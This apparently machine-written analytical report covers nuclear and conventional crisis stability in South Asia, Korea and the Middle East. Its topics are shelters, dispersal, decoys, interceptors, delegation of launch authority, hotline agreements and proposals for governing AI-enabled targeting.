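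An aircraft shelter pays for itself if it costs less than the aircraft's price multiplied by the reduction in the chance of losing the aircraft. Published estimates for a concrete fighter shelter run from a few million dollars to about $30 million. A Hindustan Times article in *Newspaper Clippings* (2025), a digest from India's defence research agency, DRDO, reported that India was about to approve six early-warning radar aircraft for about 19,000 crore rupees, or $370 million each. It also reported a planned purchase of 87 armed drones for about 20,000 crore rupees, or $27 million each.

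| | Price of aircraft | Cut in the chance of loss that justifies a $5m shelter | Cut that justifies a $30m shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning aircraft | $370m | 1.4 percentage points | 8 points |
| Armed drone | $27m | 19 points | None is large enough |

An early-warning aircraft needs a much bigger building than a fighter does, but even a $100 million building would be worth having if it cut the chance of losing the aircraft by 27 percentage points. An aircraft is also worth more than its price if the state cannot replace it during a war, or at all. Russia, for example, no longer makes two of the bomber types that Ukraine attacked.

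Air forces cannot shelter runways, so they rely on quick repairs and spare strips. Satellite pictures in the same digest show that Pakistan had repaired the runways at Sargodha by June 2025. Rahim Yar Khan has only one runway, and Pakistan was still extending its closure in mid-July, more than two months after India hit it.

Shelters reduce the fear of surprise more than any other response. In the earlier example, a government able to destroy 70 per cent of its rival's launchers was justified in striking first if the chance of an enemy attack was at least 53 per cent. For a government able to destroy only 20 per cent, the threshold was 87 per cent. Shelters move an opponent towards the higher threshold without anyone having to move a weapon during the crisis. They also give their owner time, since aircraft that can survive a first strike do not have to take off at the first alarm. The main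 danger is that a rival might attack while the shelters are being built, because it expects to lose its chance once they are finished.

Tunnels give better protection than shelters but are harder to fight from. According to *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (Bowers and Hiim, 2021), a study of South Korean strategy, North Korea has built thousands of hardened underground shelters. South Korea has responded with heavier missiles. One, the Hyunmoo-4, carries a 2,000-kilogram warhead for deeply buried targets, although one of the two tested in March 2020 failed. Another has a range of 120 kilometres and a bunker-penetrating warhead for the artillery tunnels near the border.

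An attacker who cannot break into a tunnel can still close its entrance, as Israel did in 2025. This makes tunnels less stabilizing in a crisis than they seem. The launchers inside may survive, but their owner could lose the use of them for the hours or days that matter most, and so has a reason to bring them out early. More exits reduce the pressure to do so but require more digging.

### Dispersal and movement

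An enemy can learn where a launcher is garaged years in advance. Once the launcher drives away, the enemy has to find it, fix its position and track it, and the area to search grows every minute. Ukraine saved most of its mobile air defences in 2022 by moving them a few hours before Russia attacked. Dawn expects Pakistan to protect its forces in a similar way, through mobility and deception, because many of its important military sites lie close to the Indian border.

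Keeping launchers dispersed is expensive because crews need fuel, food, guards and secure radios, and vehicles wear out. Bowers and Hiim estimate that about 73 per cent of South Korea's best strike aircraft would be ready at any time and perhaps 30 per cent of its naval fleet could deploy. If missile launchers could deploy only at the naval rate, a state would need 100 of them to keep 30 in the field. Most governments therefore keep their launchers at home and plan to send them out when a crisis begins. An attacker's best response is to have drones follow each launcher from its garage.

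The timing creates the danger, because a state that is hiding its launchers and a state that is about to fire them both begin by driving them out. Suppose India's planners think there is a 30 per cent chance that Pakistan is preparing an attack. They believe that Pakistan would certainly move its launchers if it were (say 95 per cent of the time), and that a Pakistan which was merely frightened would do so 30 per cent of the time. When they see the launchers leave, they should raise their estimate to 58 per cent:

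0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.58

If India can still destroy 70 per cent of the launchers at that moment, its threshold for attacking is 53 per cent, so it attacks. A few hours later, with the launchers scattered, it might be able to destroy only 20 per cent, and its threshold would be 87 per cent. Dispersal is therefore most dangerous while it is happening and safe once complete. Faster dispersal gives an opponent less time to act on its fear, but a sudden rush out of the bases is also more alarming.

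A state can make dispersal less frightening by doing it often. If Pakistan sent launchers out in 90 per cent of tense periods when it did not intend to attack, seeing them leave would raise India's estimate of the chance of attack only from 30 to 31 per cent. Dispersal would then also be a poor warning of a real attack, which an aggressor could exploit. Egypt held repeated exercises on the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in 1973, and used the last one as cover for the assault.

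### Decoys, camouflage and radar silence

Decoys make it harder for an attacker to know which of the objects it finds are real targets. Suppose an attacker has 100 missiles, each with a 90 per cent chance of destroying what it is aimed at, and the defender has 50 launchers. If the attacker fires two missiles at each launcher, fewer than one launcher survives on average. If the defender adds 150 decoys that the attacker cannot tell from real launchers, the 100 missiles can cover only half of the 200 objects. On average, they destroy 22 or 23 launchers and leave 27 or 28.

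Image recognition changes what makes a decoy convincing. Russian crews laid car tyres on the wings of some bombers, and in 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited this as an example of how to confuse computer vision. A program trained on pictures of ordinary aircraft may not recognise one with tyres on top, though the tyres would hardly fool a human analyst. The attacker can retrain the program on pictures of aircraft with tyres, or check the image against a heat or radar sensor. A decoy that must look right to a camera, a heat sensor and radar needs an engine or a heater and some metal, so it costs more than an inflatable one but still much less than a launcher.

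Decoys calm a crisis only if the enemy knows they exist. An attacker unaware of them will trust a false target list and strike with more confidence than it should. A government therefore gains by announcing that it has decoys, as long as it keeps secret which vehicles they are. Decoys also make damage assessment, the last stage of the targeting cycle, less reliable. This protects the surviving launchers, but it could persuade an attacker that it had destroyed nearly all the launchers and could safely go further.

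North Korea gets a similar benefit from real missiles. Bowers and Hiim point out that South Korea could not easily tell which of them carried nuclear warheads and would probably have to attack them all. This makes the nuclear missiles safer, but Kim Jong Un might then see even a limited strike on ordinary artillery rockets and missiles as the start of a disarming attack.

Keeping radars off protects air-defence batteries from radar-homing munitions at no financial cost, but it can leave crews unable to see incoming threats, as happened to Pakistan's in May 2025. An attacker can respond with decoy drones that tempt crews to switch their radars on, or with drones that recognise a radar by its shape. Early-warning aircraft can watch from far behind the border while ground radars stay off. India has fewer of them than Pakistan, which is one reason it wants six more. But if a country depends on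 a handful of these aircraft, they become very valuable targets for its enemy at the start of a war.

### Cheap interceptors

Air defence works at the strike stage, shooting down the weapon after the attacker has found and chosen its target. A defender who fires one modern Patriot interceptor at each Shahed-type attack drone spends more than 100 times as much as the attacker. CSIS analysts have estimated that the drone costs about $35,000, while US Army budget documents put the interceptor at about $4 million.

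Ukraine has turned to small interceptor drones that ram Shaheds or explode beside them. They cost a few thousand dollars each. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and half succeed, the defender spends about $6,000 per Shahed destroyed, roughly a sixth of what the attacker paid for it.

| To stop 100 attack drones | Cost |
|---|---|
| The attack drones | $3.5m |
| One Patriot interceptor for each | $400m |
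| Two interceptor drones for each | $0.6m |

The interceptor drone would have to fail about 11 times out of 12 before the attack drone became the cheaper weapon. This comparison excludes the cost of the radars, crews and many launch points that short-range interceptors need. A shot can also be worthwhile when the interceptor costs more than its target. Using a Patriot to save a $370 million aircraft from a $35,000 drone is worthwhile if enough Patriots remain for ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones cannot catch. Attackers have begun to respond with faster, jet-powered drones and with mixed salvos that hide dangerous weapons among cheap ones.

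Pakistan has started building layered defences. In *Special Report* (2026), Mandal of the defence publisher Janes describes air force footage from 7 September showing Chinese HQ-17AE short-range missiles operating alongside a Turkish anti-drone weapon and a Turkish self-propelled anti-aircraft gun. In *The sky as a minefield*, Campose (2026) urged the Indian government to create drone air-defence units for whole theatres of war and to mass-produce cheap airframes.

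Layered defence makes a crisis safer when it protects forces that a first strike would otherwise destroy, because it reduces what the attacker can gain. It makes a crisis more dangerous when the defending state also has the means to strike first, because a defence that could never stop 100 missiles might stop the ten that survived its first strike. A rival cannot tell from the batteries alone which purpose they serve.

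Iranian weapons hit bases, power stations and pipelines in Gulf states in 2026, and these states have also looked for partners. Saudi Arabia had already signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan on 17 September 2025. *Significance of the Saudi-Pakistani Defence Agreement*, a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, reports that about 25,000 Pakistani troops have since deployed there and argues that the announcement eroded the trust on which Saudi Arabia's relationship with the United States had rested. Quwa, a website that covers Pakistani defence, reports that Pakistan and Turkey have since outlined further military support under a second agreement, the Makkah Pact. Qatar, Turkey, Pakistan and Indonesia signed a memorandum on defence production in Doha on 21 October 2026.

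Extra troops and batteries may make an attack on Saudi Arabia less attractive. But an Iranian missile that hit a Saudi base could now kill soldiers from a nuclear-armed state, whose government would have to decide how to respond while also watching India.

### Larger stockpiles in India and Pakistan

If an enemy can find targets faster, a state can buy more weapons so that enough of them survive. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, an article by the Pakistani researcher Nimra Javed, argues that planners facing AI-enabled targeting cannot decide how many launchers, decoys and communication posts are enough, because the answer depends on the quality of enemy software they cannot inspect. The attacker also needs more missiles, because a longer target list is useless without weapons to fire at the targets. Javed's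 example is the US Navy's request to increase Tomahawk production by 1,200 per cent after the war with Iran. She grants that nothing shows targeting software caused the demand, and bombing on that scale would have emptied the stockpiles in any case.

Pakistan's largest recent order is for small drones. On 18 September 2026, Pakistan signed a three-year agreement with the Turkish company Pasifik Teknoloji for 100,000 MERKÜT attack drones, which pilots steer using a nose camera. Militarnyi's *Turkey to Supply Pakistan With 100,000 MERKÜT FPV Drones and Localize Production* (2026) also lists 500 larger loitering munitions, 35 unmanned helicopters and 250 ground robots in the deal, and reports that Pakistan will assemble some of the equipment. The company's earlier notice on KAP, the Turkish stock market's disclosure site, listed 500 ground robots and did not name the buyer.

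Pakistan's order is small compared with Ukraine's output of about 4.5 million small explosive drones in 2025, a rate that would fill the order in about eight days. A MERKÜT flies for 20 to 30 minutes, reaches no more than eight kilometres and scatters 1,000 three-millimetre steel balls. It could hurt infantry and damage radars or parked aircraft, but Pakistan cannot use it from its own territory against any Indian base more than a few kilometres from the border. The drones would therefore help Pakistan much more in fighting along the Line of Control than in a disarming first strike.

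Smuggling could change that, as the raid on Russia's bombers showed. In *Beyond Conventional War* (2026), an article about the deal, the retired Indian general Hasnain worries less about the conventional balance than about militants and smugglers. India's border force seized 294 drones along the Punjab border in 2024, most of them presumably carrying drugs or weapons, so smuggling networks already know how to get drones across. Hasnain adds that India might struggle to establish whether the Pakistani state was behind an attack. If the Indian air force expected a raid from inside the country, it would have good reason to build shelters, and perhaps also to act on thin evidence.

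Pakistan's longer-range weapons matter more to crisis stability. It has created dedicated rocket formations and on 13 October 2026 tested a longer-range version of its Fatah-2 ballistic missile. Its arms industry is also developing at least two one-way attack drones, one with an advertised range of 2,200 to 3,000 kilometres, though Quwa cautions that nobody has verified such figures. According to Dawn, the purpose is to survive an Indian attack and answer it with conventional weapons, without lowering the threshold for nuclear use. If Pakistan can do that, it might not have to choose between surrender and nuclear war after an Indian strike on its air bases. But Indian planners would see the same rockets as a threat to their runways and radars in the first hour of a conflict.

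Foreign suppliers have sped up the competition. In December 2025 the Pakistani business magazine Profit reported that Turkey was negotiating to assemble combat drones in Pakistan. In September 2026 the Pakistani army signed a memorandum with the American company Powerus, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan turns to US Drone Powerhouse POWERUS in push for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). A memorandum is only a statement of intent, so it is too early to count any of this equipment.

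After the war, India's defence ministry was considering fitting weapons to 200 Israeli-made Heron surveillance drones, according to the Hindustan Times article. It had also asked the armed forces to submit urgent requests for long-range missiles, loitering munitions and tanker aircraft. An Indian Express headline in the same digest describes an army AI plan that covers drone swarms and "smarter war rooms" and has a target date of 2026–27. Dawn expects India to shorten the time between detecting a target and hitting it.

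Most of these purchases help a state to strike rather than to survive a strike. Dawn wrote in May 2026 that whoever delivers the first blow in the next conflict will probably gain the decisive advantage. If both armies believe this, buying more missiles for protection will make each of them more nervous, and some of the money would be better spent on shelters.

### South Korea's plan to strike first

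South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, has the most explicit plan for conventional pre-emption. In 2012 its government announced Kill Chain, a programme to detect an imminent North Korean missile attack and destroy the launchers before they fire. A missile-defence system would intercept the missiles that survived. In 2016 South Korea added a plan to retaliate against the North's leaders. Bowers and Hiim treat the strategy partly as insurance against the United States abandoning South Korea, and show that it grew under a president who was trying to negotiate with the North. Planned spending on the three parts rose from $7.1 billion for 2016–20 to $27.9 billion for 2020–24.

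South Korea's plan is hard to carry out in the time available. It originally allowed 30 minutes between detecting launch preparations and destroying the launcher, but by 2018 the vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought North Korea could launch in about 12. Even if detection and decision took no time, a cruise missile flying at 900 km/h would cover only 180 kilometres in 12 minutes. South Korea therefore needs faster ballistic missiles, aircraft already overhead, or a willingness to fire before it sees a launcher being prepared.

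The size of North Korea's arsenal is a further obstacle, and nuclear missiles cost less to add than the conventional forces needed to stop them. South Korean lawmakers have suggested that the North has as many as 200 launchers and more than 1,000 missiles. Bowers and Hiim calculate that South Korea's F-15K fighters could carry 86 Taurus cruise missiles in a first wave, fewer than one for every two launchers, although South Korea also has ballistic missiles and other cruise missiles. The problem has since grown. In August 2024 North Korea paraded 250 new nuclear-capable launchers, according to *Lousy Deterrence Options on the Korean Peninsula* (Bowers and Hiim 2024). *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han 2026) estimates that the North has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and can make enough material for another 7 to 18 a year.

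Bowers and Hiim accept that South Korea's plan could still deter Kim Jong Un, who might hesitate to threaten Seoul if there were even a small chance of losing his arsenal. According to War on the Rocks, South Korean officials believe the conventional forces stabilize the balance. *Deemphasizing Nuclear Weapons in Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) makes a wider case for conventional strikes on nuclear forces, arguing that heavy reliance on American nuclear weapons could worsen tensions with China and fail to reassure allies.

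However, a threat that discourages bullying in quiet times can be dangerous in a crisis. If Kim feared that Seoul had misread his intentions, he might fire his short-range missiles first and hold back those that can reach the United States, hoping to deter an American reply. A South Korean strike on hundreds of military targets would also look like an attempt to destroy the regime, even if Seoul called it limited. Threats against the leadership make this worse, because a leader who expects to die has little reason for restraint and may avoid the telephone in case a call reveals his position.

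### Permission to fire in advance

Pre-delegating authority to fire removes the benefit of striking headquarters and communications instead of launchers, though it does not hide the launchers. It needs no bunker construction and few new vehicles, which makes it attractive to a poor state that needs to act quickly.

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law under which, if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" following a plan decided in advance. Kim justified the policy partly by pointing to Kill Chain, according to the Inquirer's *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* notes that the law also allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first if it judges that an attack on its leaders or important strategic targets is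 imminent. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets the automatic-strike provision as a warning that killing Kim would not remove the nuclear threat.

"Automatically" probably does not mean that a machine decides. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, points to a command body that assists Kim throughout the process. It describes an order prepared in advance for people to carry out as the likeliest of five possible arrangements.

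| Arrangement | What happens if Kim cannot give orders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Units carry out an order he prepared earlier | One transmission may fail, and nobody reconsiders |
| Devolution | A named successor decides | The successor may become a rival, or choose not to retaliate |
| Delegation | Commanders carry out a launch decision he has already made, with some discretion | He may decide too late or too early |
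| Pre-delegation | Commanders may decide to launch | They may misjudge what is happening |
| Hybrid | Only units with short-range weapons have such authority | The risk is concentrated near the front |

The automatic arrangement suits a ruler who does not trust his generals. Kim can keep warheads and missiles apart in peacetime, under separate chains of command, and join them only in a crisis. But this gives his enemies a strong reason to kill him before the order goes out. If he doubts that the order would get through, he has a reason to use his weapons early.

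Pre-delegation reduces that pressure but involves more people in the decision, and the risk of a mistaken launch grows with the number of units. Suppose each unit with authority has one chance in 1,000 of firing wrongly during a week-long crisis, perhaps because an officer mistakes a jammed radio for a sign of war. If the units' mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 2 per cent with 20 units and about 18 per cent with 200. Nobody knows the true rate, and the mistakes would be far from independent if jamming silenced many units at once. Dispersal adds to the risk because scattered units are the most likely to lose contact. Locks that need a code from headquarters reduce the risk, but they also prevent the launch that pre-delegation is meant to allow. Bowers and Hiim think North Korea's safeguards of this kind are probably rudimentary.

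Pre-delegation leaves an attacker with no good option. The attacker could leave enemy headquarters and radio links alone, but that would give up much of the value of surprise. It could try to destroy every launcher at once, but the United States and Israel could not do this in Iran. Any attack that interferes with communications, including a cyberattack or the jamming that precedes an ordinary air strike, might trigger the launch it was meant to prevent.

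North Korea appears to be moving further in this direction. Its revised constitution, adopted on 23 March 2026, gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate authority to use them. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* notes that the 2023 text made Kim supreme commander of the armed forces but had no such clause. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) interprets the delegation as covering a nuclear counterstrike. In an August 2026 update, the institute repeated its assessment that North Korea was adopting a system of nuclear command with more delegation. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the text online until November.

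The assembly adopted the amendments 23 days after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. Work on the clause may have begun before the strikes, and the 2022 law shows that Kim already feared such an attack. The constitution allows Kim to delegate but does not show whether he has done so. South Korean planners therefore cannot know whether killing him would delay a nuclear launch or cause one.

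## Agreements and crisis communication, up to December 2026

A state can bury its launchers on its own, but it needs its rival's cooperation to make sure that neither side mistakes a missile test for an attack or a stray munition for a deliberate strike. India and Pakistan have a few agreements and a military hotline for this purpose, while Israel and Iran have no such agreements or hotline.

### What India and Pakistan have agreed

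On 31 December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The text, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), requires each country to refrain from "any action aimed at" destroying or damaging the other's nuclear sites, and to give the other the latitude and longitude of its own sites every 1 January. The agreement has no inspectors or penalties. It took effect in January 1991, and the two countries exchanged lists for the 35th consecutive time on 1 January 2026, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

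The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls the agreement by India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations the only instrument between the two countries that they have "unfailingly implemented". In April 2025, Pakistan threatened to suspend all its agreements with India after India suspended the treaty on sharing the Indus rivers. The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations* reported that the nuclear agreement nevertheless held through the fighting in May. Neither country has much reason to break it, because bombing a reactor next door would gain them little and both would risk the fallout. A breach would also be easy to detect from satellite images and radiation readings.

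The agreement does less to protect nuclear weapons. Its definition covers any installation with nuclear material "in any form", which could include a warhead store. But the Stanley Center says only that the two countries exchange the coordinates of "at least a set" of their facilities, and a government that listed its secret stores would be giving its enemy a target list. The words "aimed at" also exclude accidents, so a loitering munition that ran out of flight time and fell on Kirana Hills would not have broken the agreement. According to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, India has repeatedly proposed extending the ban to civilian and economic targets, and Pakistan has refused.

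A second agreement, signed in October 2005, requires India and Pakistan to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs as *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, requires at least three days' notice before a five-day launch window. The launch site must be at least 40 kilometres from the border and the Line of Control, and the planned impact area at least 75 kilometres away. Arms Control Today noted at the time that the agreement does not cover cruise missiles, although Pakistan had tested its first that August.

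The India-Pakistan agreement on advance notice of ballistic missile flight tests played no role in the May 2025 conflict, because it covers only tests, not attacks. It also excludes cruise missiles, which mattered in March 2022, when India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. India acknowledged the accident two days later, and Pakistan complained that it had not been told immediately.

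### The hotline and the American intermediary

On 10 May 2025, Pakistan's director of military operations waited four hours to speak to his Indian counterpart by hotline. Indian officials say their director was in meetings when the first call came. Clary, writing for the Stimson Center, thinks the Indian government was probably deciding what its director should say. Pakistan's diplomats in New Delhi repeated the request for a call shortly after noon, about an hour before the two directors spoke.

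The hotline worked once both governments wanted to stop, but it was no use for asking urgent questions during the fighting. Another channel, between the two national security advisers, had helped defuse earlier crises. About a week before the war, Pakistan made its intelligence chief national security adviser, apparently to revive that channel, but its military later said the two advisers had not spoken directly.

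Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, did much to get the two sides to talk. He offered Pakistan's army chief American help in starting "constructive talks" with India. The offer was a real inducement to Pakistan because India has insisted since 1972 on settling their disputes without outsiders. Rubio then spoke to India's foreign minister. According to an Indian journalist close to the government, the minister replied that any proposal had to come through the military hotline. Clary notes that Iranian and Saudi ministers also visited both capitals around that time, but finds no sign that any other mediator was as effective.

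Rubio announced that the two countries would hold talks on "a broad set of issues at a neutral site", but India quickly denied agreeing to the broad agenda or the neutral site. Clary suggests that India may have offered something narrower, which American diplomats described in terms that Pakistan would like. Such vagueness can help end a war quickly, but it can also make a government warier of the same mediator next time. India has also denied President Trump's claim that he used trade concessions to end the fighting.

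### Israel and Iran

Israel and Iran have no diplomatic relations, no hotline and no agreement on missile tests or nuclear sites, so they send messages through other governments. In late December 2025 Israel told Iran through Russia that it would not strike first, and Iran replied that it would not attack pre-emptively either, according to *With tensions high, Israel and Iran secretly reassured each other via Russia* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

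A mutual promise not to attack first helps two states that fear a surprise attack only if they believe it. Israel offered Iran such a promise to keep it out of a planned Israeli campaign against Hezbollah in Lebanon. Iranian officials welcomed the message but suspected that the United States might attack them while Israel dealt with Hezbollah. About two months later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran together.

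Iran already had reason to be suspicious because Israel had struck in June 2025, two days before a round of talks between Iran and the United States. Israel Hayom (2025), citing the Washington Post, reported that Trump and Netanyahu had used deception to hide the coming attack. A source said that reports of a rift between them were false but helped draw attention away from the planning. Using diplomacy as cover makes surprise easier once, but it gives the target less reason to trust later reassurances, even sincere ones.

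In March 2026, American officials said Russia had given Iran information that could help it hit US warships and aircraft, according to an AP report published by Fortune (2026). The officials had no evidence that Russia was telling Iran how to use the information.

The United States, which had mediated between India and Pakistan, was now itself at war with Iran. It could still restrain Israel to some extent. The Nightly's *US warned Iran about Israel's aims to assassinate leaders* reports that American officials gave this warning during the war. On 7 June 2026 Israel struck Iran despite Trump's objection. Axios' *Behind the scenes* (2026) reports that Rubio and Israeli officials had discussed which targets Israel would hit, and that Trump said he had the strike "limited". Iran could not rely on this restraint, since Israel had gone ahead anyway and the United States bombed Iran again later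 that month.

Qatar and Pakistan took over as mediators. They worked together at talks in Switzerland in June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Swiss talks put Qatar, Pakistan at the center of US-Iran de-escalation*. By 1 December the process had been stuck for months, according to Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026). On 4 December Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, invited both sides to Islamabad, as Bukhari and Sultan (2026) reported in *Pakistan PM offers to host Iran, US talks in Islamabad*.

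Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026) describes an interim deal that Qatar has drafted. The United States would lift its blockade and release some frozen Iranian assets, and Iran would admit international inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the Strait of Hormuz under an arrangement it has made with Oman, and nuclear talks would follow. The United States does not accept the arrangement with Oman.

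Xinhua also reports, citing Axios, that Vice President Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials on 3 December to make sure they gave Iran the same message. Qatar usually speaks to Iran's foreign minister, the speaker of its parliament and the head of its top security council, while the United Arab Emirates has built a channel to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards. With two channels, Washington can compare what different Iranian factions say, but any discrepancy between the channels could look like a trick. This kind of mediation suits a negotiation that lasts for months, but it would be far too slow to explain a stray missile before the other side responded.

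### Proposals for AI-enabled targeting

No agreement between regional rivals deals with AI-enabled targeting. South Asian Voices proposed in April 2026 that India and Pakistan agree on which kinds of target are especially sensitive, clarify incidents quickly over their hotlines, audit old target data and make human checks more thorough. Either state could audit its data and improve its human checks without an agreement, but its rival could not verify that it had done so. An agreement on sensitive targets would be easier to verify but much harder to reach.

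**No-strike lists.** India and Pakistan could extend the 1988 approach to bases that hold both nuclear and conventional forces. Software would help with compliance because it can exclude any target within a fixed distance of a listed site, which a tired officer might forget to do. Satellite images would reveal most violations. But without inspections, nobody could tell whether a listed site held nuclear weapons, so a state could list an ordinary air base to protect its fighters. Capping the number of listed sites would limit such cheating.

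The radius of an exclusion zone would also be hard to agree on. Suppose a warhead store lies ten kilometres from an air base. A two-kilometre radius around the store would leave the base open to attack, but a munition searching for radars around the base could still stray into the zone. A ten-kilometre radius would also protect the runway, which an attacker would be unlikely to accept.

India would lower its risk of nuclear retaliation but give up part of the option to disarm Pakistan, an option Clary and Narang believe it has been developing. Pakistan would have to reveal some of what it now hides, and listing its mobile launchers would give away their positions. The most realistic version is therefore a list of fixed sites that both sides already know about.

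**Rapid clarification.** After a mistaken strike, the attacker has a strong reason to explain itself before the victim retaliates. The trouble is that a deliberate attacker could also claim it was a mistake. Suppose the victim thinks a strike was equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. It expects a call saying "this was an error" in 90 per cent of accidental cases and 80 per cent of deliberate ones. The call then raises its estimate that the strike was an accident only from 50 to 53 per cent:

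0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

A government's claim that a strike was a mistake is more convincing if it comes with something a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to give, such as a six-hour halt to strikes in the area or the munition's flight record. If 90 per cent of mistaken attackers would offer this but only 10 per cent of deliberate ones would, a victim that had put the chance of a mistake at 50 per cent should raise it to 90 per cent. The victim could compare the flight record with its own radar tracks and the debris. But the record might reveal how the weapon navigates, and the attacking government would have to admit a failure to its own public during a war.

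How quickly a message is sent also depends on who is allowed to send it, as the four-hour wait in May 2025 suggests. The 2005 missile agreement includes a short form on which the sender fills in little more than the dates. A similar form for mistaken strikes, which duty officers could send without waiting for ministers, would cost almost nothing.

Only the state that owns an archive of old target data can audit it, because the entries reveal its sources. It has good reason to do so, since bad entries waste missiles and can lead to disasters like the strike on the school at Minab. Five analysts working 2,000 hours each could spend an hour on every entry in a list of 10,000 in a year. But cleaner data also makes a surprise attack more effective, and a rival that learned of the audit might mistake it for preparation for an attack. Starting with the places where a mistake would be worst, such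 as schools, hospitals and bases that may hold nuclear weapons, would prevent the most dangerous errors without adding much to the attacker's advantage.

**Human checks.** South Asian Voices recommends that operators confirm civilian, dual-use and dual-capable targets with several sources. A rival could not observe this. Inspectors or courts in the attacking country could examine records of who approved each target, how long the approver took and what they looked at, though usually only after the war. Commanders have some incentive to comply because they want to hit the right targets, but they are also under pressure to keep up the pace of strikes.

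Limiting the full check to sensitive targets would reduce the conflict between care and speed. American forces hit about 500 targets a day at the start of the 2026 war. If 5 per cent of a list that size were sensitive, assigning two analysts for an hour to each of those 25 targets would take 50 hours of work, or about seven people on eight-hour shifts. The analysts would need a source independent of the one the software used.

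### Geneva and the military-AI summits

The widest negotiations concern autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed to finish a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

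The convention's parties agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument but left open whether it would be binding. Campaigners were disappointed, but a diplomat told AFP that a binding protocol was still possible. The drafting, like the convention's other decisions, requires consensus, so any one opponent could still block such a protocol.

Regional powers disagree about regulating autonomous weapons. Pakistan was among the first governments to call for a ban, in 2013, while India has argued that a binding treaty would be premature. In December 2023, when the UN General Assembly voted to request a report on these weapons, Pakistan voted in favour, India voted against, and Iran, Israel and Turkey abstained. Pakistan has the most to gain from limits on a richer rival's technology, and Israel and Turkey sell weapons that such rules might cover. These interests may explain their votes, but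 Pakistan's position could change as its own drone industry grows.

The military-AI summits cover more kinds of software but have less legal force, since none of their texts is binding. The Netherlands hosted the first in February 2023, and Israel attended without signing the closing statement. At the second, in Seoul on 9–10 September 2024, participants issued a "Blueprint for Action". SIPRI lists it among the statements in which nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Spain hosted a third in February 2026, where neither the United States nor China signed the closing declaration.

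The Geneva talks concern weapons that find and attack targets with little or no human involvement, so decision-support software mostly falls outside them. The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia is a clear example of what negotiators have in mind, and *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (Singh, 2026) describes how it renewed pressure for rules before the conference. If a program proposes a launcher as a target and an officer approves the strike, a human has formally made the decision, even if the officer spent 20 seconds on it.

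A rule on decision-support software would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can examine a drone, but the same program might both manage supplies and rank targets, and a state could change it overnight. Yet SIPRI's concern about conventional AI and nuclear escalation includes this kind of software, because an opaque recommendation can push a commander towards acting. A state could sign a strict treaty on autonomous weapons and still use systems like Maven and Gospel.
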